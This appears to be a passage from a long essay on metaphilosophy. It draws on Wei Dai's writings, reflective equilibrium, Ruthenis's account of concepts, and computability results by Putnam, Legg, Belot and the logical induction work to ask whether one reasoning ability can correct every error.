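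The parody about astronomy also suggests that the ability to philosophise is a side effect, since eyes that evolved to spot predators turned out to work on stars. One reader replied that ancient people navigated by the stars, so evolution might have selected for stargazing directly. The parodist doubted that people did this before they farmed. Another reader said they could barely see the stars with one eye without glasses, but were fairly sure they could see a predator.

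The parody explains how astronomy could begin, but it doesn't suggest that eyesight is enough to finish it. People can't see radio waves however hard they look, so astronomers built instruments that work on different principles from the eye to detect them. If the ability to philosophise resembles eyesight, people may need something quite different to discover what it misses.

### Shared skills, different conclusions

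One reader, returning to the thread after eight years, suggested that philosophical skills might be nearly universal even though philosophical ideas are as specific to humans as their ethics. People have an urge to find simple approximations to things, including their own decisions. These range from narrow ones, such as "chocolate is usually nice", to broad ones, such as the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C usually prefers A to C. On this account, philosophy is our name for the broadest approximations. Broad approximations exist because the mind reuses its parts. People want many different things in much the same way, so a good description of wanting covers many cases.

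A creature that made decisions by a different mechanism could have the same urge to simplify and arrive at a different philosophy. Both would have the skill, but neither could use the other's conclusions to check its own, and it would be unclear when one of them had a blind spot. Dai's intuition was that if the universal prior is wrong, it is wrong for everyone, and a mind that can't see this is defective. He asked how we could tell whether that intuition is correct, but did not answer.

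An urge to simplify can also create errors. Approximations leave things out, and people who all prefer simple ones may leave out the same things. The rule about A, B and C, for example, is only usually true. Someone who treats it as a law of rational choice may dismiss the exceptions as confusion.

### A slow method for every problem

Dai gave a fuller account of the ability in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*. People can sometimes tell that a situation is unlike any they have dealt with before, and they feel confused instead of confidently applying old habits. They then philosophise, which Dai thought might be a way to solve any problem. He argued only that we don't seem to have any reason to think it isn't.

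The method is also very slow. Dai thought that one person working alone has little chance of reaching justified confidence about many philosophical problems in a lifetime, and humanity has worked on some for thousands of years without finishing. So it makes sense to use philosophy to find faster methods. For example, people worked out how to do science and used it to study falling stones, instead of continuing to philosophise about each one.

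Philosophy's slowness would explain why a single method that can solve everything has left so much unsolved, but it also makes the single-ability hypothesis hard to test. A method that will succeed after ten thousand years and one that will never succeed may look the same for the first three thousand. Mathematicians can end an argument with a proof that others can check, but Dai suspected that no fixed number of rounds of argument would settle every philosophical question. He compared philosophy to Jürgen Schmidhuber's general Turing machine, an imaginary computer that may keep revising its answer and gives no signal when it has finished.

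One reader denied that philosophy solves problems at all, saying that philosophers are good at asking questions and separating out manageable ones for other sciences to answer, but bad at finding answers themselves. Another replied that physics is still philosophy, just marked off from the rest. They disagree partly about what the word "philosophy" means. But if the first reader is right, an ability to philosophise might let people suspect an error without letting them correct it, in which case the single-ability hypothesis would be false.

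The method also depends on people feeling confused at the right moments. A third reader suggested that even a Bayesian agent could have something like this feeling. Suppose it sees a coin land heads 1,000 times and becomes very confident that the coin always lands heads. When the coin finally lands tails, the agent's beliefs spread out over other possibilities, and it starts to explore. This works only if the agent already has other possibilities to consider and something surprising happens. The woman who forgets that she forgot her promises is never surprised by her memory, so she has no reason to philosophise about it.

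### Proposing, evaluating and changing one's mind

Dai divided philosophical reasoning into three activities. People propose ideas, arguments and objections, and they evaluate the ones they have. The ideas they have considered also change some hidden state of their minds, which affects what they propose next and how they evaluate it.

A famous problem about gambling shows how the three work together. Two players each put 32 coins into a pot, and the first to win three rounds will take all 64. They have to stop when one player leads by two rounds to one. How should they divide the money?

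In 1494, the mathematician Luca Pacioli proposed dividing such a pot in proportion to the rounds each player had won, which would give the leader about 43 coins. In 1556, Niccolò Tartaglia pointed out that this rule could be absurd, since a player who led by one round to none would take everything, even if the game had hardly begun. In 1654, Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat proposed looking at the rounds still to come. If the leader wins the next round, he gets all 64 coins. If he loses it, the players are level and should take 32 each. He is therefore certain of 32 coins and has an even chance of the other 32, so his fair share is 48.

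People who understood this began to think of uncertain prospects in general, not just the one in the puzzle, as having a value they could calculate. This way of thinking suggested new proposals about annuities and insurance and gave them a new standard for judging old ones. Dai thought it would be very hard to teach a machine this change in the hidden state by example, because nobody can observe the state directly. New ideas are also too rare to provide many examples of how people come up with them.

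An error in evaluation can survive all of this. Suppose a judge of gambling disputes assumes, without ever putting it into words, that people have a claim only to what has already happened. He will reject Pascal's argument because it relies on a round nobody played. (The mathematician Gilles de Roberval made a related complaint about Fermat's method, which counted rounds the players would not have needed.) A more intelligent judge with the same assumption could list every possible continuation of a much longer game, but would reject the list for the same reason.

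Persistence might help him if his evaluations are a little erratic. Suppose he has a 1 per cent chance of accepting the correct argument the first time he considers it. If that chance stays the same, he has about a 95 per cent chance of accepting it at least once in 300 attempts. But rejecting an argument often makes people take similar arguments less seriously. If each rejection halves his chance of accepting it next time, his chance of ever accepting it is less than 1 + ½ + ¼ + ... = 2 per cent, even if he thinks about it forever.

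The judge might also discover the error through another of his judgements. Suppose a man burns his neighbour's wheat a week before the harvest, and the judge awards the neighbour the value of the harvest, although it never happened. If the judge notices that this award conflicts with his rule about gamblers, he can ask which of the two to give up.

A defender of the single-ability hypothesis could say that noticing and resolving this conflict is what the ability does. But it worked here only because the judge had a second standard without the same fault. If he had been equally unfair to farmers, he would have been consistent and had no conflict to notice. The ability to philosophise may therefore need a variety of heuristics to work on.

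A reader of *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* proposed building better and better models of philosophical reasoning, and trusting them once they kept agreeing with one another and with careful human reasoners. Dai replied that the models could fail on whole classes of problems that nobody tests because nobody has realised they exist. The consistent but unfair judge is a smaller example of the same problem.

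### Where reflection ends up

Philosophers already have a method for correcting the standards they use to evaluate things. Nelson Goodman described it in the 1950s for rules of inference, and John Rawls later applied it to justice and named it reflective equilibrium. A person starts with general principles and judgements about particular cases. When a principle conflicts with a judgement, she revises whichever she finds less convincing, and continues until they all fit together. She may revise anything, including the standards she has been using, so the method is probably the closest thing to a worked-out version of the single ability.

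A common objection is that the result depends on the starting point. Suppose Anna's moral principles imply that she should give away 40 per cent of her income, but her judgements about particular cases imply 10 per cent. Each time she reflects, she moves both figures towards each other by a quarter of the gap between them. The gap halves every time, and after ten rounds both figures are almost exactly 25. Ben reflects in the same way but starts with 10 and 2 per cent, so he ends up at 6.

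Both of them have reached equilibrium, so another thousand years of the same reflection would not change their answers. If there is a correct percentage, at least one of them has the wrong one. Neither can find out whether their own answer is wrong by checking whether their principles fit their judgements, because each person's principles already fit.

Besides averaging numbers, real people consider new facts, rival theories and one another's objections, and many defenders of reflective equilibrium insist that they should. If Anna and Ben meet and take each other seriously, they may agree on 15 per cent. But that figure also depends on where they started, and a third person could move it again. Their agreement would be better evidence if people who started almost anywhere ended up at the same figure. This happens in arithmetic, where two people who get different totals can usually find the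 mistake.

A commenter on Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction* made a similar point about the order in which people learn things. Someone who plans to learn everything relevant to ethics has to decide whether to begin with world history, Western philosophy or Eastern philosophy, and what she reads first will affect how she understands the rest. The commenter doubted that even a perfect memory and a billion IQ points would ensure that she judged every idea fairly, regardless of when she came across it.

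The same commenter compared reflection to factoring an enormous number. After a century of searching, a man has found the factors 2 and 7, and guesses that what remains is prime. Somebody tells him another factor, and he checks it and corrects himself. Then somebody hypnotises him into believing that the number is 2 × 2. He thinks he has learned something both times. A reliable method of reflection has to distinguish these cases, but hypnosis has interfered with the part of him that would do so.

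Another participant replied that factoring has a right answer that doesn't depend on how anyone looks for it, whereas a person's "true values" may just be whatever she would arrive at by a process she endorses. On that view, Anna and Ben might both be right. This weakens the objection about starting points for personal values, but it helps little with questions such as whether the universal prior is mistaken, where most people think the answer should not depend on who is asking.

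### Is it one ability?

Everything so far has treated the ability to philosophise as a single thing that a reasoner has more or less of. In an exchange with Dai about *My take on agent foundations*, a 2018 forum post, the post's author thought that rationality, skill at philosophy and skill at reasoning about how to do philosophy blur into one another, so that anyone with enough of one has enough of all three. A good enough philosopher would work out what it means to act rationally and then do so, and a rational enough person would be good at philosophy because philosophy is much like science. Its data are people's intuitions about what concepts should mean, and its hypotheses are definitions meant to fit them, though the data are scarce and unreliable.

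Dai found this plausible but was not convinced. He suggested that philosophical competence could be a vector (a list of separate scores) instead of a single number. A person might be very good at spotting contradictions and very bad at thinking of new concepts. In that case, a high score can't always make up for a low one, and "enough" ability means enough of every kind. Dai still thought it more likely than not that someone good enough at philosophy would also be good enough at reasoning about how to do it.

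He had other doubts about the links between these skills. Someone could discover an excellent procedure for doing philosophy but be unable to carry it out efficiently. Or a robot with a simple fixed routine might be given a philosophy module whose only output is a loudspeaker. The robot could announce what it would be rational to do and then carry on with its routine. Dai also asked where the intuitions come from. People start with different ones, and having good ones seems to be an important part of being a good philosopher, but it is not obvious that a rational person would have them. A scientist with bad data can build a better instrument, but it is less clear what a philosopher with bad intuitions should do.

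Dai's experience in cryptography made him more sceptical that intelligence and care are enough for good philosophy. Cryptographers have to be highly intelligent and careful because other clever people are constantly trying to break their systems. Yet as far as he could tell, most of them were not particularly good philosophers. He guessed that they might lack good philosophical intuitions, beginning with the intuition that philosophy is important. This is his impression of his colleagues, and he didn't say how he judged their philosophy. If it is right, people whose work involves questioning an opponent's assumptions don't automatically become good at questioning their own.

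In his competition essay *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, Thane Ruthenis explained cases like this differently. He thought researchers who can invent new concepts in their own field could probably philosophise well too, but are not interested. Dai would call that lack of interest itself a philosophical error. It could also be a self-shadowing blind spot, because someone who sees no point in philosophy will not do the philosophy that might change her mind.

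Ruthenis had a more precise idea of what the ability is. He thinks that philosophical reasoning finds concepts that divide some part of the world into pieces people can study separately. Let *L*₁, *L*₂ and so on be the detailed facts about a subject, and let *H* be a proposed set of concepts. The concepts are good if, once we know *H*, the other details tell us almost nothing more about any one of them:

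P(*L*ᵢ | *H*, all the other *L*s) ≈ P(*L*ᵢ | *H*)

Suppose half the children in a clinic have measles. Of the children with measles, 90 per cent have a fever and 90 per cent have a rash. Of the others, 10 per cent have a fever and 10 per cent have a rash. A doctor without the concept of measles notices that the symptoms go together, since half of all the children have a rash but 82 per cent of those with a fever do. A doctor who knows that a child has measles puts the chance of a rash at 90 per cent whether or not the child has a fever. The concept of measles explains why the symptoms go together, so she can study fevers and rashes separately.

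On this account, applying existing concepts is not philosophy, however difficult it is. An engineer who turns the specification for a nuclear reactor into instructions for manufacturers is doing hard work, but with concepts that others have already worked out. Finding new concepts takes many examples and much trial and error. People tend to discover that a concept is bad when they apply it to new cases. Chemists once explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston, but metals gain weight when they burn, so the phlogiston in metals had to have negative weight.

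Ruthenis argued that any efficient agent with limited computing power would become a competent philosopher, because good concepts reduce the computing power that thinking requires. This is the best argument for Dai's suggestion that philosophical ability is nearly universal. It also explains why the Bayesian machine would be an exception. Unlike real minds, the machine has unlimited computing power, so it doesn't need to save effort by inventing concepts.

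However, the argument is partly true by definition, because Ruthenis counts a system as generally intelligent only if it can discover new concepts. The pressure to think efficiently also corrects only errors that make thinking less efficient. An agent that can predict and plan perfectly well with a mistaken idea of, say, personal identity would gain no efficiency by correcting it. So the argument gives us reason to expect many minds to philosophise, but not to expect them to remove every blind spot.

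Deciding which facts to include in *L* is also difficult. Ruthenis regards this as an open question in general, and admits that in ethics it involves a value judgement. For example, someone summarising a society's values has to decide whether to count those of violent criminals. Anna and Ben could follow his method perfectly and still disagree because they chose different facts to explain.

He also treats wisdom separately from philosophy. His wise person considers both whether a conclusion seems right and how well the way of thinking behind it has worked before. A man who has to get up early decides at one in the morning that one more chapter won't hurt, and keeps deciding this until twenty to seven. A week later, the same reasoning seems just as convincing, but he remembers what happened and goes to bed. This check can catch a faulty evaluation without identifying the fault. But it needs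 a record of past results, and a mistaken theory of rational choice doesn't produce an obvious bad result the way a night without sleep does.

*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) presents Williamson's view of philosophy as one more science. If he is right, people can philosophise with the ordinary abilities they use for everything else, and there may be no special ability to look for. The paper argues that progress in philosophy would then be more likely to keep up when machines automate science.

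This would make the evolutionary puzzle easier, because ordinary abilities have obvious uses. But it would weaken the single-ability hypothesis, since people often have blind spots in ordinary inquiry and correct them with the help of experiments. And calling philosophy a science doesn't show that its methods are as good at finding errors as those of other sciences. Dai objects that people have explicit accounts of how mathematics and science work, such as axiomatic set theory and the universal prior, but nothing comparable for philosophy. Williamson's defenders could answer that Dai himself thinks the universal prior is flawed. They could also answer that mathematicians proved theorems for two thousand years before anybody had axiomatic set theory, so people can evidently be good at something long before they can explain how they do it.

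### The hope of 2010 and Dai's later view

The 2010 suggestion assumed that people already had the ability to philosophise and that raw intelligence might increase. In July 2026, by contrast, Dai said that people were bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, and did not realise how bad. He thought they lacked a workable moral framework, were easy to manipulate with flattery and plausible philosophical arguments, and pursued status but rarely discussed it openly. He also thought they didn't understand what philosophy is, and so didn't know how to fix many of these problems, even in principle.

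Dai chose these flaws because they seemed hard to fix even with help from AI or enhanced intelligence. Dai therefore comes close to denying that greater intelligence is what people need to overcome them. Overconfidence is especially hard to fix because people who think they are good philosophers have little reason to check whether they are. Greater intelligence may make them better at defending their mistakes and give them more successes elsewhere to be proud of.

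He still had some hope. People seem to have made progress on such problems over a very long time, and he called this progress mysterious, much as he had in 2010. He therefore wanted to preserve the conditions in which it happened and prevent anyone from permanently derailing it. He called this process the Long Self-Correction and said it might not succeed.

The philosopher Toby Ord, who proposed the Long Reflection in his book *The Precipice*, replied that he saw the two ideas as parts of the same thing. He was encouraged by three thousand years of progress, often made by a tiny number of people in difficult circumstances. He thinks humanity should succeed if it removes the traps and allows enough time, ideally thousands of years. He was also unsure what exactly it means to say that humans are bad at philosophy, which is a fair question, since there are no better philosophers to compare them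 with.

Ord's hope resembles the limit reading of the single-ability hypothesis, in which reflection eventually removes each error. Dai worried that the process could settle on a wrong answer, or that people could end it too soon because they were confident they had finished. Ord expected traps to develop slowly enough for people to recognise and avoid them. That seems reasonable for a trap such as a censorious government, which some people will resent from the start, but less so for a shared mistake that makes people feel they have nothing left to correct.

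Dai and Ord both rely on a history of progress that neither can fully explain, and that progress may have had little to do with any single ability. The commenter who worried about the order in which people learn things also noticed that other people often prompt self-correction, and thought moral progress came largely from ideas spreading among many people with different blind spots, who could point out one another's mistakes. If so, even a large increase in one philosopher's intelligence could be less useful than a few colleagues who disagree with her.

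## What can be proved about a method meant to escape every error

We can't learn from the history of ideas whether self-correction has a limit, because nobody knows which errors remain. Logicians have studied a much simpler reasoner, a program that reads a sequence of 0s and 1s and predicts each bit before it arrives. A permanent error for this program is a pattern it never learns. This model leaves out most of what philosophers do, but logicians can use it to prove results about every possible program, including those that revise their own methods.

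### Putnam's argument

In the 1950s the philosopher Rudolf Carnap was working on an inductive logic, a set of rules for how strongly any body of evidence supports a prediction. According to Sterkenburg (2018), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, Hilary Putnam took Carnap to be designing a universal learning machine. In 1963 Putnam published a proof that no such machine can exist. He required that the machine eventually learn every pattern a computer could produce, and that it be a program a computer could run.

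For any program that always guesses the next bit of a sequence, we can build a sequence that it gets wrong at every step. The first bit is the opposite of the program's first guess. We then show the program that bit, make the second bit the opposite of its next guess, and continue in the same way. A computer can produce this sequence by running the program and flipping each guess, so there is a computable pattern that the program never learns.

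Suppose, for example, that a program guesses whichever bit has been more common so far, and guesses 0 when there is a tie.

| Bits so far | Guess | Next bit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |

Anyone watching can see that the bits alternate. A program that starts with 0 and then always guesses the opposite of the last bit gets everything right after the first guess. But that program gets every bit of 1, 1, 1, 1 and so on wrong, while the majority rule predicts that sequence correctly after the first bit. For each computable pattern, some program predicts it perfectly, so Putnam's argument doesn't produce a pattern that defeats every program. It shows that no single program can learn every computable pattern.

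Carnap answered that a learning rule need not catch every pattern. One of Putnam's examples was a row of objects in which those at prime-numbered positions are red. Carnap said no physicist would seriously consider such a law, and he was content with laws under which each object depends on a fixed number of those just before it. Putnam thought scientists could discover the prime-number law with the methods they already have, so a good account of those methods should allow for it. Carnap's answer may be good enough for physics, but it doesn't help the single-ability hypothesis, which covers every error, including those that seem too odd to consider.

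### Can the program change its method?

The majority rule fails every time on 1, 0, 1, 0, so a program that counted its mistakes would detect the failure and could try something else. Suppose a new program counts the mistakes of both the majority rule and the alternating rule and follows whichever has made fewer, using the majority rule when they are tied. It learns both of the patterns above. But it has an opposite sequence of its own, which begins 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. The new program switches back and forth between its two rules and gets every bit wrong.

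Adding a rule such as "after ten mistakes in a row, do the opposite of what you were going to do" doesn't help, because the opposite sequence is built from the method with that rule included. If a computer could work out each change of method from the bits so far, the original method and all its changes make up one program, and Putnam's argument applies to it. The argument also applies to a person who questions her methods, and then her way of questioning them, if a computer could in principle do everything her brain does. Many scientists believe it could, but nobody has proved it.

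A bystander can guess correctly by running a copy of the program, seeing what it is about to guess, and saying the opposite. She needs hardly any more computing power than the program has, and no better judgement. She is a little like the friend who points out forgotten promises. Unlike the forgetful woman, the program can detect that it keeps failing, but it can't find a change that helps.

Putnam thought that scientists escape the argument. On his account, they wait for people to propose theories and use the earliest proposal that fits the data so far. If anyone proposes the true theory, scientists will eventually adopt it and never give it up. Sterkenburg objects that this moves the difficulty to the supply of theories. No program can list all the computable patterns without also listing some programs that get stuck and never finish. So if a program supplies the theories, it will leave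 out some true ones. If the theories come from somewhere else, the scientists have help that Putnam denied to Carnap's machine, and a Bayesian with the same supply would do equally well.

Dai's model of philosophical reasoning separates proposing ideas from evaluating them. If the ability to philosophise covers only evaluating, it might work on every question, but only once somebody has proposed the right answer. If it also covers proposing, and brains compute, Putnam's argument applies to it. A defender could say that creative intuition does something no computer can do, but it is hard to see how anyone would test that claim.

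### Programs that don't always answer

Putnam's proof assumes that the method makes a guess at every step. Belot explains in *Mechanical Turkeys* how much more a program can learn if it is allowed to get stuck on some inputs and never answer. One such program uses a numbered list of all programs. After seeing *n* bits, it searches only about the first log₂ *n* programs on the list for one that reproduces all the bits so far and gives a next bit, which it uses as its guess.

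Each program on the list can cause the method to make only one wrong guess, because that guess shows that the program doesn't fit. The method therefore makes at most about 20 wrong guesses in the first million bits. If program number *N* produces the pattern, the method always finds an answer once it has seen 2^*N* bits. Its error rate falls to zero on every computable pattern, which is probably as close as any program comes to what the single-ability hypothesis requires.

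However, the program sometimes searches forever. It can't output "I don't know" instead, because it can't distinguish a search that will fail from one that needs another hour. If it could, it could output 0 whenever the search was going to fail, and so would always answer. But Belot shows that no program that always answers can do better than coin tossing on every computable pattern. Even a program that sometimes gets stuck will keep making occasional mistakes forever on some patterns.

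A Bayesian with a computable prior can match any of these programs if she only has to give the right bit a probability above one half. But to match the most powerful of them, her probabilities must repeatedly come arbitrarily close to 50–50 on some patterns, however much data she sees. She also can't assign probability 1 to the pattern being produced by a computer, even if she knows that it is.

### More patterns need a longer program

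In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg measured the complexity of a pattern by the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. He proved that a predictor that eventually learns every pattern of complexity up to *n* must itself be at least about *n* bits long, even if it has unlimited time, memory and data.

The proof follows easily from Putnam's. Suppose a predictor is 1,000 bits long, and the instructions for running it and flipping its answers take another 100. Then 1,100 bits are enough to produce the sequence that it always gets wrong, so the predictor can't learn every pattern of up to 1,100 bits. It may still learn some patterns much more complex than itself. For example, a program that always guesses 0 will eventually stop making mistakes on any sequence that becomes all zeros after some point, however complicated the beginning is.

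Legg also described a predictor that does learn every pattern of complexity up to *n*. It runs all programs of up to *n* bits side by side and predicts with one that agrees with the data. Some of these programs get stuck and never print another bit, so the predictor needs a rule for when to stop waiting for them. Legg therefore gives it the number of programs that go on printing forever. Once that many have printed enough bits, it can drop the rest. The number takes only about *n* bits to write down, but no single program can calculate it for every *n*, so somebody would have to supply it.

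This resembles the case-by-case reading of the single-ability hypothesis, because learning more patterns always requires more of something. But the predictor already has unlimited raw intelligence and needs more information in its method instead. It can't always get this information from the sequence. Legg proved that for every *n* there is a computable sequence that no predictor shorter than *n* bits ever learns, however much of the sequence it observes.

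One large exception is that a short program can learn every pattern whose *n*th bit, at least from some point on, takes fewer than 2^*n* steps to compute. It runs every program of up to *n* bits for up to 2^(*n*+1) steps each, and predicts the next bit using the first one that matches the bits so far. The sequence that always does the opposite of what it predicts takes too many steps to compute to be one of these patterns, so it isn't a counterexample.

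By the thousandth bit, the limit is 2^1,000 steps, or about 1 followed by 301 zeros, which is far more than anything in the observable universe could have carried out. So if the patterns that people need to learn come from ordinary physical processes, one fixed method could learn them all, limited only by computing power. This supports the single-ability hypothesis, although the method would need an absurd amount of computing power. It is also unclear how to express a mistake about personal identity, for example, as a wrong guess about the next bit.

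A reasoner could have a very general ability to learn without being able to prove that it has one. Legg proved that, for any consistent system of mathematical axioms rich enough to discuss the matter, when *n* is large enough the system can't prove that any particular predictor learns every pattern with complexity up to *n* bits. If there were such a proof for *n* = 1 million, a short program could search through all possible proofs until it found one, then print the predictor that the proof was about. The predictor would then have a short description, which contradicts Legg's earlier result that it needs about a million bits. He estimated that the problem begins at around *n* = 1,000.

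### Randomness and outside help

A program can avoid being wrong every time by tossing a coin, which will make it right about half the time whatever the sequence. But mixing coin tosses with calculation doesn't reliably do better. Legg points out that an opponent can estimate how likely the program is to guess each value of the next bit, then make the bit the less likely one. The program's chance of being right then never rises significantly above one half, and the randomness doesn't help it learn the pattern.

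Information from outside can help more. If a learner and its teacher are both programs, and the teacher's advice depends only on the bits so far, together they form one larger program, which has its own opposite sequence. They may still learn far more than the learner could alone, as Legg's extra number shows. To escape Putnam's argument completely, the learner would need a source of information that no program could imitate.

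If the method could consult a true halting box, like the one the aliens offered to sell, it could learn every pattern that an ordinary computer can produce. This doesn't contradict Putnam, because producing its opposite sequence would now require a halting box too. Ord and a co-author explain in *The Diagonal Method and Hypercomputation* that arguments of this kind lead to a contradiction only if a type of machine can do the flipping for machines of its own type. Machines with halting boxes can do this for one another, so each of them fails to learn some pattern that another can produce. Sterkenburg (2026) notes in *Solomonoff Induction* that the same thing happens with more powerful boxes, at every level of a standard hierarchy of uncomputable problems.

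### Right in the end, without knowing it

A predictor has to answer before the next bit arrives, but philosophers can take their time and change their minds. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Dai compared philosophy to a general Turing machine, which can also revise its answers. An ordinary Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, gives its final answer when it stops. A general one may run forever, and it solves a problem if it changes its answer only finitely many times and the last version is right.

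A machine that is allowed to change its answer can solve the halting problem. Given a program, it writes "runs forever" and begins to run the program. If the program stops, the machine changes its answer to "stops". It makes at most one change and always ends up with the right answer. But even if "runs forever" has been on display for a century, the program may still stop tomorrow. Nobody can add a light that comes on when the answer is final, because an ordinary computer could then solve the halting problem by waiting for the light, which Turing's proof rules out.

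E. Mark Gold and Putnam each studied this kind of computation in 1965, Gold under the name "limiting recursion" and Putnam as "trial and error". It can settle more questions than ordinary computation, but not all of them. For example, no trial-and-error machine can correctly decide for every program whether it stops on every input. The machine can try the inputs one by one, but if the program runs forever on one of them, no amount of running it will confirm that. Gold later applied the same idea to learning, and Legg's results use a similar standard, under which a predictor has learned a pattern if its mistakes eventually stop, even if nobody knows when.

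The halting machine is a good model of the limit reading of the single-ability hypothesis. Suppose it works on all programs at once and starts by assuming that each one runs forever. It will eventually correct every mistaken assumption, but at every moment infinitely many mistakes remain, because infinitely many programs that will stop have not done so yet.

Philosophy is not guaranteed to settle down like this. A general Turing machine can also go on editing forever. Dai thought that if such a machine were the only way to solve some very important problems, people should try to work out how it operates and copy it. If they couldn't, they should put "layers and layers of protection around it".

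People also have to act before they know whether an answer is final. Sterkenburg raises this problem for ideal predictions that a computer can only approximate increasingly well. At some point, someone has to use the current approximation. If a program decides when to stop, the whole procedure is an ordinary computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. If no program could decide, saying that the ideal predictions are within a computer's reach is misleading.

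### A market in mathematical claims

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a standard for a reasoner's confidence in mathematical claims it has not yet had time to work out. They treat degrees of confidence as market prices. Each day the reasoner sets a price between 0 and 1 for every claim, and a share in a claim is worth 1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. A separate process gradually publishes proofs.

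Traders buy and sell shares at these prices. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount but its possible gains grow without limit. An outcome counts as possible if the proofs published so far don't rule it out. The reasoner satisfies the logical induction criterion if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can exploit its market.

For example, the square of any odd number leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 8. Suppose a reasoner hasn't noticed this and prices the claim at 0.60 for each new odd number. A trader buys one share, waits for a proof, collects 1, and then buys a share in the next claim. The trader can never be more than 0.60 behind, and after 1,000 proofs it is 400 ahead. To satisfy the criterion, the reasoner must move its prices for such claims towards 1, eventually without waiting for each proof. This looks quite like learning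 from a pattern in one's own mistakes.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer can satisfy the criterion, which may seem surprising after Putnam's argument, although their algorithm is far too slow to use. Consider the claim that this claim's own price today is below 0.50. If the price is below 0.50, the claim is true, and otherwise it is false, so the price is always on the wrong side. A reasoner that satisfies the criterion prices such claims closer and closer to 0.50. Traders have to vary their orders smoothly with the price, so they can't make unlimited gains from tiny differences around 0.50. Like Belot's Bayesian, the reasoner copes by staying almost perfectly undecided, though a bystander can tell whether the claim is true by looking at the price.

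### Does the criterion capture escaping every error?

In *My take on agent foundations*, Alex Zhu said he thought the criterion was a necessary and sufficient condition for not getting stuck forever in an "epistemic pit". His idea was that a reasoner never gets out of a pit if and only if its prices contain a pattern that some trader could exploit forever. If he is right, checking whether a way of reasoning satisfies the criterion would show whether it avoids every permanent error. Zhu didn't expect a safe AI to reason much like the published algorithm, which he valued mainly for showing that the criterion can be satisfied.

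Dai replied that research of this kind improves a machine's general rationality but doesn't directly help it to philosophise. He thought that even if MIRI solved every open problem on its agenda, it couldn't build an AI that was good at philosophy. Another participant said the purpose was to understand good reasoning well enough that developers would not be "flying blind", rather than to verify that a system makes no errors. Rocket engineers likewise need orbital mechanics even when they can't prove that every part will work. Neither of them addressed whether Zhu's two conditions are equivalent.

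They don't seem to be, if a pit means any permanent error. Traders have to be efficient, meaning that the time they take to work out their orders grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. If a pattern of mistakes takes too much computation for any of them to find, it can last forever without violating the criterion. Allowing every computable trader wouldn't solve this, because no computable reasoner could then satisfy the criterion. A trader with more computing time could work out the reasoner's opposite sequence and bet on it.

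The criterion also sets no deadline. If a reasoner satisfies it, the reasoner would still do so if its prices for the first million days were replaced with nonsense, since no trader can make unlimited gains in a million days. A million days is more than 2,700 years, about as long as people have been writing philosophy. Nobody could tell from a record of that length whether a reasoner satisfies the criterion.

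Philosophical claims raise a further difficulty, because a proof may never arrive to settle the bet. Suppose a reasoner sets a price of 0.30 for the claim that it is rational to take only the closed box in Newcomb's problem, and 0.50 for its denial. If exactly one of them is true, a trader can buy both for 0.80 and hold shares certain to be worth 1. If the reasoner keeps making this offer, the trader's gains grow without limit, so the two prices must eventually add up to about 1.

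That still leaves the reasoner free to settle on 0.30 and 0.70, or on 0.70 and 0.30. A trader who is sure that taking one box is rational can keep buying at 0.30, but without a proof, the trader's possible losses grow along with the possible gains. Adding axioms about rational choice could allow a proof to settle the matter, but philosophers disagree about the axioms too. Two reasoners could both satisfy the criterion and still disagree forever, like Anna and Ben.

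## How many loosely coordinated heuristics could avoid failing together

A sequence that one program can't predict may be easy for another. The many-heuristics hypothesis depends on something similar being true of people's rules of thumb. A person judges a question by several rules that she picked up at different times and for different reasons. If one rule contains an error and another doesn't, they will sometimes lead to different answers. She notices the conflict, and some mental process settles it, with luck in favour of the rule that works, even if she had never suspected the faulty one.

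The heuristics have to be separate enough to make different mistakes, but they must sometimes be applied to the same claim. A chemist may demand three repetitions before he believes a laboratory result, yet believe any rumour about his neighbours. His two standards of evidence conflict, but he won't notice unless he applies both to the same claim.

### Stopping an argument without refuting it

Suppose the treasurer of a village hall has £8,000 in the bank for a new roof. A friend who imports wine offers her 10 per cent for a three-month loan. She reasons that the hall doesn't need the money until spring, that her friend has always paid his debts, that he has already sold the wine, that the committee would be glad of another £800, and that the offer will expire before the committee meets. She concludes that she should lend the money now and tell the committee later. She can find no flaw in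 this argument, but she also has a rule against lending other people's money without asking.

The rule gives her a reason to stop and perhaps check again, but it doesn't show her which step is false. When she rings the buyer, she learns that he has ordered the wine but can still send it back.

Stopping would have been sensible even if she had never found the fault. If each of the five premises has an independent 90 per cent chance of being true, there is a 59 per cent chance that they all are. The rule also draws on evidence she has never seen, because people adopted it after many other treasurers had lent money they fully expected to get back. But the rule can be wrong too. If there were a flood and she couldn't reach the committee, it would stop her from spending the roof money on boats. She would then need a conflicting rule about saving lives.

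In an online exchange with Dai, a critic defended this sort of reasoning on a larger scale. The critic thought people need both precise reasoning about outcomes and broad rules that seem robustly good, even when nobody knows exactly why the rules work. Grand political projects tend to go badly once their supporters ignore rules such as "don't kill people". Nobody can predict all the ways others will react, so even a careful calculation of consequences leaves a lot out. The critic also thought it was no coincidence that people arrive at some of the same rules, such as protecting free speech, from very different starting points.

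Dai thought the overlap might well be a coincidence, and asked why such rules would be robust without an explicit principle for adjusting them to new circumstances. The critic had already conceded that many broad rules break down when the survival of humanity is at stake, though fewer than people think. If rules are reliable because people tested them on past cases, many of them may fail together on a question unlike any past case, and questions that call for philosophy are often of this kind.

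One commenter under *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* thought a clash of heuristics might explain how Dai discovered the idea that an agent should sometimes follow the policy it would have chosen before seeing the evidence, instead of updating on the evidence in the usual way. The commenter traced this idea to feelings of pride, dignity and honour, which people developed by dealing with one another. An honourable man repays a stranger he will never meet again, even though he already has the money and gains nothing by returning it. Dai replied that he had first thought of the idea while working on a puzzle about what people can infer from their own existence, and did not see what pride or honour had to do with it. Some other pair of intuitions may have clashed, but the example shows how easy it is to invent a suitable heuristic after the fact.

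### Minds made of many parts

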